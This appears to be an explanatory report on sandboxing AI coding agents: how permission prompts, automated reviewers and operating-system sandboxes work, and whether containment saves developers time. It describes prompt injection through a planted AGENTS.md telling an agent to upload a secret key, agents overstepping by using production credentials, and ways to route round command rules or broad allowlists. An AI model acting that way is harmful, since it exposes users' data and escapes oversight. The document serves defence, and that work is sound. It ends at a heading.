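# When containing AI agents also makes developers more productive

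## AI coding agents and the ways they are contained

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. Widely used examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the agent inside the code editor Cursor. Unless restricted, an agent has the same permissions on a computer as the person who started it, so it can delete their files, read their saved passwords or push code to their employer's servers. Containment means limiting what an agent can read, change or contact, using controls outside the model. Engineers call the environment that enforces these limits a sandbox.

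Containment is a safety measure that limits the damage an AI agent can do if it makes a mistake or is hijacked. Some forms also save developers time or make an agent's results easier to repeat, so developers may switch them on without thinking about safety.

### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose one test in a project fails, a test of a function that reads dates. The developer types a request to find out why and fix it. Two pieces of software then take turns. The model runs on the provider's servers and produces only text. A program on the developer's laptop, the harness, passes the request to the model along with a list of tools, and carries out the tool calls that come back. The work might go like this:

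1. The model replies with a call to run the test suite. The harness runs the command and returns the output, an error message with a file name and a line number.
2. The model calls for that file, then for a search of every other place that uses the function. The harness returns the text.
3. The model sends an edit, and the harness writes it to disk.
4. The tests run again and fail for a new reason: the project needs a date library that the laptop lacks. The model calls the package manager, which downloads the library and runs its install script.
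5. The tests pass. The model replies with a short summary and no further tool call, which ends the loop. The developer reads the changes and commits them.

Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that this cycle of thought, tool call and observation is the main control structure in seven of them. The cycle stops when the model signals completion or the budget runs out. Aider instead has the user pick the files, then automatically reruns the checks and sends any errors back to the model for a limited number of attempts. Every agent in the set that gives the model autonomy lets it read, search, edit and execute.

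Most of the danger comes from running commands. A shell command can do whatever the logged-in user can do, and it can start other programs with the same permissions. The install script in step 4 is code that neither the developer nor the model has read.

### What can go wrong

The simplest way an agent can cause harm is by mistake. While deleting temporary test files, for example, it might get a path wrong and delete a folder of real data. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, also gives the example of an agent clearing a production database.

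An agent can also do more than anyone asked. For example, if the date test needs a database, the agent might find the production password in a configuration file and use it to connect. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it tricky to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning. The action looks like ordinary problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised.

Attackers can also hide instructions in content the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Zed, the maker of a code editor, describes a developer who asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change to an open-source project. The change modifies AGENTS.md, a file in which projects leave guidance for agents, to tell the agent to upload a secret key to the attacker's server. Zed says this has already happened. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, with good reason,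 because an attacker deliberately picks the worst action the agent's access permits.

Telling the agent to behave helps with all of this, up to a point. Current models follow instructions well, but as VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* puts it, instructions "aren't enforcement". (VS Code is Microsoft's code editor.)

### Permission prompts and bypass mode

The older safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Products usually let the agent run harmless commands without approval and show a prompt for the rest. VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists commands that need approval by default, including those that delete files, kill processes and download from the web. A known weakness of prompts is approval fatigue, in which a person who answers many of them pays less and less attention to each.

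Developers can write rules that approve or block commands by name, but these rules can let through more than developers intend. Zed points out that a rule against `git` does little when the agent can run `git` through a second shell or a Python script. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, users were also giving the agent more power than they intended by approving commands as innocent-looking as `find`, and the company chose to build a sandbox rather than write ever finer rules.

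Some products now use an automated reviewer, a second model, to approve or block risky actions instead of asking the person. In Claude Code this is called "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the person is asked to approve actions again after the reviewer blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

Bypass mode removes permission prompts without adding a sandbox. Cursor calls its version Run Everything, and Codex has a flag nicknamed `--yolo`. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag amounts to bypass mode on a bare laptop, but in a virtual machine there is still a boundary around the agent. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells users to run the flag only inside such a boundary, and Docker's sandbox product starts Cursor's agent without prompts by default.

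A prompt, then, governs whether an action runs. A sandbox governs what the action can reach once it does, whoever or whatever approved it.

### Kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of containment uses rules that the operating system enforces on each command. On a Mac, the mechanism is Seatbelt, which Chrome's sandbox also uses. On Linux, many agents use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside a namespace, a private view of the system that contains only the folders someone has placed in it. With no folders, even a command that prints "hello" fails, because the system cannot find the program to run. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Landlock as its Linux mechanism, with bubblewrap as the fallback.

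Whatever the mechanism, child processes inherit the limits, so the library's install script has the same restrictions as the command that launched it. The limits don't necessarily apply to the whole agent, though. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the agent's file-editing tools or its MCP servers, the helper programs that connect it to other services.

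Windows had no ready equivalent, so OpenAI built its own. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* recounts that the first prototype tried to cut off the network by pointing common tools at a dead address, but a program could bypass this by ignoring those settings and opening its own connection. The current version enforces the limit by running commands under a separate Windows user account and using a firewall rule to block all outbound traffic from that account.

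A container goes further and gives the agent its own file system and processes, usually with the project folder shared in from outside. The whole agent can run inside it, including its helper programs. A container still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. Code running in the container can also get at everything else in it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that with Codex's own restrictions off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

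A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which Anthropic rates as the strongest separation. Small, fast-starting versions such as Firecracker are called microVMs. An agent inside a virtual machine has less direct access to the developer's real files and tools. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a throwaway virtual machine from Microsoft, but rejected it partly because Codex needs to work on the developer's actual copy of the project. Docker's sandbox product deals with this problem by synchronising the project folder into a microVM.

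Some agents run on a remote machine instead of the developer's laptop. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and Codex's cloud version runs in containers at OpenAI. The agent then can't reach the files on the developer's laptop, but it still needs access to the code repository. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. Cursor's cloud agents run without ever asking for approval.

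Developers who run several agents at once often give each a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* notes that this keeps the sessions' files apart but doesn't limit what a command can touch elsewhere on the machine, so worktrees alone don't contain the agents.

### Disposable environments, snapshots and network limits

Some features of a sandbox concern how long it lasts and what it can contact, whichever kind it is.

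A disposable environment, which engineers call ephemeral, is a sandbox that the system creates for one task and deletes afterwards. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, a developer who asks for a "remote" environment gets a new sandbox, while one who supplies the identifier of an old sandbox gets it back with all its files and installed packages.

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state that someone can restore later. DARS-Agent, one of the research agents in Rombaut's set, works without snapshots. It tries several alternatives at each decision, and to return to an earlier point it resets its container and replays every action from the start, which takes more work as the sequence lengthens. Checkpoints in VS Code are similar to snapshots but more limited. They restore the project's files and the chat, but they don't reverse completed commands, network requests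 or deployments.

Under a network-off default, the agent's commands cannot reach the network unless someone allows it. The model still works because the harness that connects to it is outside the restriction. Codex's cloud version installs the project's libraries in a setup phase with the network on, then has the agent work offline. It removes the passwords and keys used for setup before the agent starts.

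An allowlist is the list of network destinations a sandbox may contact. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested address against the list. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* cautions that a broad entry such as github.com can be used to smuggle data out.

### The same task inside a sandbox

Now the developer gives Claude Code the same request on a Mac, with the tool's sandbox on and sandboxed commands approved automatically. The sandbox doesn't change what the model's provider receives, which still includes the request and the text of every file the model reads.

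The first change is that Claude Code runs the tests without asking for permission, because Seatbelt lets the test command write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. Claude Code still reads and edits the date function under the usual permission rules, since the file tools work outside the sandbox.

The developer notices the sandbox when the agent tries to install the missing library. The package manager needs to connect to an address that nobody has approved yet, so a prompt appears. In auto mode, the automated reviewer handles this request instead. Codex's defaults would also call for approval here. Once the developer agrees, the install script runs inside the sandbox. If it tries to write elsewhere in the home folder, the write fails, whether the script is malicious or just keeps its cache there. The model receives the error and may propose running the command again outside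 the sandbox. With manual approvals, according to Anthropic, that proposal triggers a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title.

Sandboxing also changes how some of the earlier mishaps turn out. A mistaken deletion fails only if the folder is outside the project. The agent can probably still read the production password, because sandboxes tend to restrict writing much more than reading. Codex, for example, can read files almost anywhere by default. But the agent can connect to the production database, or send the key to an attacker's server, only if somebody has allowed that address.

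Containment doesn't make the developer's final review any less necessary. Zed observes that an agent that can write only to the project can still add a build script there, and that the script runs with full permissions when the developer later builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

### Which products ship a sandbox

Most of the major coding agents now include a local sandbox, but only some turn it on by default. The default settings below come from late-2026 documentation from OpenAI, Cursor, Anthropic and GitHub, VS Code's settings list, and Zed's release announcement.

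| Product | Local sandbox by default | Network access for sandboxed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Off until someone allows it |
| Zed | On since release 1.14 | Off until someone allows it |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode | Allowlist of package registries and common developer sites |
| Claude Code | Off | Approval for each new address |
| GitHub Copilot (app and command line) | Off | Open |
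| VS Code | Off | Open unless the user restricts it |

Cursor introduced its recommended mode, Auto-review, in May 2026. It runs shell commands in a sandbox where it can and sends the rest to an automated reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, relies on an automated reviewer alone unless the user adds a sandbox. Copilot's sandboxes are newer and reached public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still labels sandboxing a preview feature, and experimental on Windows.

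There is less evidence about Antigravity, Google's desktop coding tool. According to Google documentation quoted in an undated post by the blogger DeepakNess, the tool's terminal sandbox is off by default and available only on macOS, though the default might change.

An agent's commands may run outside a sandbox even when the user has turned one on. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has changed a setting to forbid it, while the Copilot app refuses to run them.

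## What it means for containment to pay for itself

A sandbox takes time to set up, and it sometimes blocks commands the developer wanted to run. In return it may save time and prevent losses. Its net value to the person or company using it is

N = G + A − C

where

- G is the productivity return: the developer time or output gained, leaving out the value of any harm avoided.
- A is the user's own expected loss avoided: the cost of each possible accident or attack, times the drop in its probability.
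- C is the cost of setup, upkeep, failed commands and computing.

Containment pays for itself in productivity when G is at least as large as C, with A set to zero. A developer who thought agents never made mistakes would still want a sandbox that met this condition. Many sandboxes that fail it are still worth having, because the losses in A are real. But developers notice G every working day, while most of the accidents in A never happen, so someone who has never lost a database may treat A as zero, whatever its true size.

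### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer spends 4 hours setting up a sandbox, then half an hour a week on upkeep, mostly fixing commands that fail inside it. Whether the sandbox saves at least that much time depends on how the developer would otherwise run the agent.

If the sandbox replaces manual permission prompts, it saves the developer 1 hour a week because most commands run without asking. Upkeep takes half an hour of that, so the developer recovers the 4 hours of setup after 8 weeks.

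A developer who already uses bypass mode has no prompts to get rid of. The sandbox might still save 0.2 hours a week, because failures are easier to trace in a clean environment. That is less than the upkeep, so the developer falls another 0.3 hours behind every week and never breaks even.

| Alternative | Saved per week | Upkeep per week | Balance after 8 weeks | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
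| Manual prompts | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0 | +22 hours |
| Bypass mode | 0.2 hours | 0.5 hours | −6.4 hours | −19.6 hours |

The number of weeks to break even is the setup time divided by the net weekly saving, which is the time saved each week minus upkeep. If upkeep is as large as the time saved, containment never breaks even. The time saved depends on how many prompts a developer would have answered, and the result for a whole company depends on how many of its developers use bypass mode. Developers with an automated reviewer are probably closer to the bypass case, since the reviewer already approves actions without asking them.

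The safety benefit also depends on what the developer would do without a sandbox, but probably in the opposite direction. A person who reads each prompt already catches some bad commands, so a sandbox adds less protection. In bypass mode, a sandbox may be the only thing protecting the developer's files. A sandbox therefore often saves the least time for the developers it protects most.

For the bypass user in the example, A would have to be 19.6 hours in the first year to make up the difference. If a serious accident wastes 100 hours of work, the sandbox would need to lower the yearly probability of one by about 20 percentage points.

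### When the harm falls on someone else

If a hijacked agent publishes a malicious version of a software library, it harms everyone who installs it as well as the developer. The social value of containment is therefore N plus the expected harm avoided for other people.

Suppose the sandbox saves the bypass user 5 hours a year in expected losses and saves other people 40. The developer's net value, N, is 5 − 19.6 = −14.6 hours in the first year, so a developer who considers only that won't adopt it. Including the 40 hours saved for other people, the social value is +25.4 hours. Private and social value have opposite signs only in cases like this. If N is already positive, the developer adopts the sandbox anyway and other people benefit too. If the total is negative even with their benefit included, the sandbox isn't worth adopting.

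The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms to others that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Liability and damage to reputation can shift some of the cost back to the company, which in effect moves it into A.

A sandbox can also be worth having for a company but a nuisance to the developer who has to install it. The developer spends the 4 hours and puts up with the failed commands, while the employer bears most of the loss if the production database disappears.

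Something similar can happen between the company that makes an AI model and the companies that use it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can pay for more safety training before they compete for customers. The provider's spending reduces accident costs for every firm, but the provider can't recover all of that benefit through fees, so it may spend too little. But competition generally leads the firms to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

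Tsoy's model covers safety training and everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. The bargaining problem could plausibly apply to sandboxes too, since a vendor that builds one pays all the engineering costs and recovers only the extra amount customers will pay. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

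### Private and public benefits from one purchase

Economists call it joint production when one activity yields several outputs, and sandboxing is an example. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around AI models, calls the sandbox "not merely a security fence" because isolation also makes failures easier to diagnose and changes easier to roll back.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out what happens when one purchase produces both a private benefit and a public one. In their model, each unit a person buys yields β units of a benefit that only the buyer enjoys and γ units of a benefit that everyone enjoys. The person keeps buying until

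p = βv + γw

where p is the price, v is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of the private benefit, and w is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of the public benefit. What the public benefit is worth to everybody else doesn't appear in the equation. If β is zero, the purchase is a pure public good, and the buyer's own share of the public benefit is the only reason to contribute.

Cornes and Sandler prefer the term "easy riding" to "free riding", because people typically contribute something, but less than they should. They measure it by dividing the amount people actually buy by the amount that would be best for the group. The standard expectation for a pure public good was that easy riding gets worse as the group grows. With joint production, where a purchase brings both private and public benefits, it can get better or worse. If those benefits are complements, meaning that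 more of one makes people want more of the other, a person may even buy more when others do.

Cornes and Sandler's main example is NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member no matter who paid for it, so an ally could spend less as others spent more. The doctrine of flexible response, which they date to 1973, required European members to be ready for a conventional attack on their own soil. Conventional forces mostly protect the country that has them. Cornes and Sandler predicted that allies would therefore be less inclined to cut spending when others raised theirs, or would even raise their own, and they report that a test on nine allies strongly supported the prediction.

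For sandboxes, this suggests that a larger G should lead more people to adopt containment, including people who don't care about anyone else's safety, but they may not adopt enough of it. Limiting writes to the project folder can replace many permission prompts, so a developer may do it to save time. Narrowing an allowlist from all of github.com to one repository saves no time and will probably cause some commands to fail. If the data at risk belongs to customers, much of the benefit also goes to them. A developer who considers only G and C would therefore limit writes but not narrow the allowlist.

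### If it pays, why doesn't everyone have it?

One objection is that companies like saving money, so they would already use sandboxes if sandboxes paid for themselves. Low adoption would then be evidence that G is smaller than C.

Economists had a similar debate in the 1990s about whether pollution rules could pay for themselves. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) claimed that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that cover some or all of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more. This became known as the Porter hypothesis. For instance, when regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, the company redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

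Porter and van der Linde argued that companies miss profitable improvements because they have incomplete information and limited attention. They were answering the standard objection that companies would already have made any such improvements, just as someone would already have picked up a $10 bill lying on the ground. They pointed to Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that companies reported paid back their cost within two years, yet the companies made them only after joining. This is decent evidence that profitable improvements can go unnoticed, although companies that volunteer for an energy programme may have more to gain than most.

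Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, thought such savings were special cases and tiny next to the cost of controlling pollution. By their figures, reported in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, against estimated savings of less than $2 billion. They argued that a few success stories were to be expected among hundreds of thousands of regulated firms. They also asked officials at Dow and three other firms that Porter and van der Linde had cited. Each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall.

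Palmer and colleagues have the stronger argument about the average case. A 2% offset falls far short of covering the cost, and a list of successes can't show what usually happens. But the Dow redesign did save money. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes one way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. The returns to research are very uneven, so a few innovations can save a lot of money while the average one doesn't cover its cost. The returns to sandboxes may be uneven too. A small team can learn very little about its own return from a case study of one company with thousands of prompts a day.

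There are several reasons why a company might not have a sandbox that would pay for itself.

One is missing information. Few teams are likely to have timed how long they spend on permission prompts, and without that number they can't calculate G. Or the information may exist but not reach the person who decides. Ambec and colleagues discuss a model in which managers exaggerate to their own firm how much new technology costs, because they gain from doing so.

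The fixed work of setup and upkeep can also keep a team from adopting a sandbox that would save it time. In the worked example, each developer does the setup alone. If one person could set up and maintain the sandbox for a team of ten, each developer's share would fall to 0.4 hours of setup and 0.05 hours a week of upkeep, and even the developers in bypass mode would break even in under three weeks. This may still go undone, because each developer is right that the sandbox isn't worth 4 hours of their own time. A vendor that ships a working sandbox can spread the work over far more people.

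A similar problem affects research into better safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, argues that AI safety research has high upfront costs and produces knowledge that competitors can use. Companies therefore probably do too little of it.

People also put things off. Setting up a sandbox takes 4 hours this week and saves half an hour a week from then on. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which managers keep postponing profitable investments because the costs come before the returns, and a regulation makes the company better off by requiring the investment. Even without procrastination, a busy team may have better uses for the time. Shaw and Stroup, who take Palmer and colleagues' side of the argument, repeat this point in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, writing that effort spent on environmental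 innovation can't go to a company's other opportunities.

The $10 bill argument is also weaker when a tool is new. GitHub's agent sandboxes are only months old, so low use of them is little evidence of whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. If developers try a working sandbox for several months and then turn it off, that is much better evidence that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

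### The warning from home insulation

Energy efficiency seemed to be another way to save money that people were passing up. Engineers calculated that insulation and better heating would pay for themselves, and economists wondered why households didn't buy more of them.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested whether home energy improvements pay for themselves, using an experiment on about 30,000 Michigan households within the largest US home efficiency programme. The improvements cost about twice as much as the energy they saved. The engineering model had predicted more than three times the actual savings. Even counting the benefit to society from lower emissions, the average return was about −7.8% a year.

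Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, which is evidence against the common explanation that such shortfalls occur because people with insulated homes turn up the heating. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) examines the causes of the gap in a similar programme in Illinois. Errors in the engineering models, mostly about wall insulation, could account for up to 41% of the gap, differences in the quality of the work for 43%, and changes in how people used their homes for only 6%.

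Both of the larger problems could easily affect estimates for sandboxes. Multiplying the number of prompts removed by the seconds each one takes gives an engineering forecast that will be too high if developers were doing something else while the agent waited. Quality of work matters too, because a badly configured sandbox can block the test suite and take up more time than the prompts did.

An error as large as Michigan's would reverse the favourable result in the worked example. If the developer replacing manual prompts saved 20 minutes a week instead of the forecast hour, the saving would not cover the half hour of upkeep, and that developer would never break even either. This is a good reason to prefer measurements of working teams over a vendor's projection, and to include the time people spend fixing the sandbox.

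### The negative alignment tax

Researchers have made a similar argument about AI safety in general. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the money, time or ability given up to make an AI system behave as intended.

The AI company AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that the tax can be negative, meaning that a safety technique makes a model more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers developed the technique for safety, but AE Studio thinks the leading AI companies adopted it mostly because it made their models more useful and they couldn't compete without it.

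People who rate answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. A commenter on the post reasonably objected that the model would probably have been even more useful if raters had ignored harmlessness, since users often complain about refusals. This is the baseline problem from the worked example. Human feedback has a negative tax compared with an untrained model, but probably a positive one compared with a model trained only to be helpful. AE Studio accepted that labelling a whole technique as having a negative tax may be too simple, and the post calls the idea speculative.

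A second commenter pointed out that safety work can improve AI on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. Similarly, some sandbox features can save time even if the full set of limits needed to stop a serious attack takes more time than it saves.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, a follow-up essay from 2025, lists ten papers as evidence, but the list is weaker support than its length suggests. Several of the papers describe ways to make models better at mathematics or planning, which many people would call capability research. Another describes a way to reduce the loss of abilities during safety training, which means the training had a positive tax to begin with. AE Studio also does alignment research and uses the essay to ask for government funding, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

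Other research finds that the safety tax is sometimes real. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training made models worse at reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one means less of the other. Measuring both should be easier for containment than for training, because a sandbox leaves the model unchanged. A team can give the same agent the same tasks with and without the sandbox and compare the results.

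If companies prefer safety work that also helps their products, their research should reflect that preference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it reduces capability only slightly and is simple to implement. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on human feedback, which improves products, made up 39% of the papers. Studies that deliberately create misaligned models to learn from them made up 1%, and none covered safety between multiple AI systems. Delaney and colleagues expected both areas to stay neglected without outside funding.

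This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Human feedback also protects a company's reputation by making chatbots less offensive, and companies don't publish everything they do. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, came second with 24%, although it probably did little for products at the time. The category closest to containment, techniques for making a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned, had no papers.

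## Fewer interruptions: replacing permission prompts

The worked example assumed that replacing manual prompts with a sandbox saves a developer an hour a week. Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have published counts that we can use to roughly check that assumption. But an automated reviewer can remove nearly all the same prompts without a sandbox, so the saving also depends on what else the developer has switched on.

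### How a sandbox removes prompts

Without a sandbox, the harness has to decide whether to ask before a command runs, mostly from the command's text. With a sandbox, the harness can run the command first, because the operating system will stop anything out of bounds:

1. The model sends a command, and the harness starts it inside the sandbox without asking.
2. The operating system checks the command's file access and network connections against the limits.
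3. If the command stays inside the limits, it finishes and the model receives the output. Nobody has had to decide anything.
4. If the command tries to cross the boundary, that operation fails, or a proxy holds the connection.
5. A person or an automated reviewer decides whether to let it through.

Skipping the prompt in step 1 is reasonable only if the sandbox limits access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

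When a command fails in the sandbox, Cursor lets the user skip it, run it once without restrictions, or add it to a list of commands that always run without restrictions (*Terminal*). The last choice prevents future prompts by giving up containment for that command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same problem with "always allow" buttons across many products, and notes that a sandbox avoids the problem only if someone has configured it correctly.

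The number of prompts that remain depends on where the boundary is. By default, an ordinary web request crosses the boundary in Codex, while most package installs stay inside it in Cursor. OpenAI (2026) publishes a configuration from its own use of Codex that lets the agent write anywhere in the user's development folder. This avoids prompts when a task involves several projects, but a mistaken deletion could then affect all of them.

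### Anthropic's 84% and Cursor's 40%

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's February 2026 post, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The gap probably comes more from how often each product prompted users before sandboxing than from the quality of the sandboxes. Claude Code originally prompted users before almost every file change, shell command and network request. Cursor's users already had allowlists that let many commands run without a prompt, so a sandbox had fewer prompts to remove.

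Both numbers come from companies describing their own products, and both count stops rather than finished work. An agent that stops less often may get further in the wrong direction before anyone notices. Many stops also have nothing to do with permission, so a sandbox would not prevent them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons it had stopped in 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code. In 35% it was offering the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it was clarifying a vague request, and in only 11% it was seeking approval or confirmation.

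### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are more useful because they separate the sandbox from the reviewer. Codex's optional automated reviewer, called Auto-review, decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

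- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed to cross the boundary and went to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With the sandbox and manual approval, a person would have faced 720 prompts. Adding the reviewer reduced that to 3, which is 240 times fewer and consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the use case, environment and sandbox configuration.

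Crediting the sandbox with 9,280 avoided prompts and the reviewer with 717 probably overstates the sandbox's share, because many of the 9,280 actions were presumably things like reading a file, which most products allow without asking. The sandbox's share depends on how many prompts there would have been without it, and the snapshot doesn't include that number. The Anthropic and Cursor figures allow two rough estimates. If the remaining 720 prompts reflect an 84% cut, there would have been 4,500 without the sandbox, compared with 1,200 if they reflect a 40% cut.

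| Assumption | Prompts with neither | Removed by the sandbox | Then removed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action would have caused a prompt | 10,000 | 9,280 | 717 |
| Sandbox cuts prompts by 84% | 4,500 | 3,780 | 717 |
| Sandbox cuts prompts by 40% | 1,200 | 480 | 717 |

This comparison is crude because it mixes figures from three companies, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the baseline. The sandbox removes about five times as many prompts as the reviewer in the second row, but fewer than the reviewer in the third.

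### From stops to hours

To convert a count of prompts into hours, we need to know how much time each prompt takes. No published study appears to have timed programmers as they answer an agent's permission prompts. The closest measurement comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, such as booking a ride or deleting a file.

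People who approved every action spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the actions automatically, and people spent 120 seconds on the other 10. Removing 8 prompts saved 22 seconds, or less than 3 seconds per prompt, probably because the model handled the easy ones, which people would have approved quickly. A sandbox also tends to remove easy prompts, because the commands that stay inside it are usually routine. This is another reason a forecast based on the average time per prompt is likely to overestimate the time saved.

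Suppose a developer's agent takes 500 actions a day, so that 10,000 actions are four weeks of work. The 500 is an assumption. It implies between 60 and 225 prompts a day without a sandbox, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily. The hours saved each week would be:

| Cost per prompt | Sandbox, 84% cut | Sandbox, 40% cut | Reviewer added to the sandbox |
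|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 8 seconds | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 60 seconds | 15.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The 15.8-hour figure can't be right, because prompts would have been taking up almost half the working week and developers would surely have noticed. With the two lower estimates of time lost, the sandbox saves between 0.1 and 2.1 hours a week, a range that includes the invented hour from the worked example. The sandbox saves enough time to make up for half an hour of weekly upkeep in the 84% case but not in the 40% case.

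These figures cover only the developer's attention. A prompt also stops the agent until someone answers. This usually matters little, because the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and the developer is probably still at the screen. But the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026. If a developer goes to lunch for an hour and the agent hits a prompt after five minutes, the agent does nothing for the other 55.

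For unattended work, whether any prompt appears matters more than how many do. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions crossed the sandbox boundary. If crossings were independent, a 50-action run would have about a 98% chance of triggering at least one prompt, even with the sandbox on. Adding the reviewer lowers that chance to about 1.5%. Crossings probably cluster, so 98% is too high, but the comparison should still hold. A sandbox with manual approval makes supervised work smoother, but it doesn't let a developer leave the agent unattended unless someone widens the boundary or tells the agent to give up on anything outside it.

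Cursor has similar data. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in the mode that combines Cursor's sandbox and reviewer include at least one interruption. They also mention enterprise customers that previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, a figure unrelated to the 40% fall in stops.

### What the prompts were catching

Removing prompts reduces safety somewhat if people were using them to stop harmful actions. Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, the rate had risen to 97%.

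A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, and it approves 99% of the requests it sees because most are harmless. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people pay less attention, that newer models propose fewer bad commands, or both. Claude Code users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those presented for approval, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different design.

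Developers' own accounts suggest that many prompts go unread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people tend to understate. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that, in a much smaller group of 16, only 3 people read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

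Careful reading may not be enough either, because a prompt often shows a command without showing its effects. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

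#### The study of 1,053 testers

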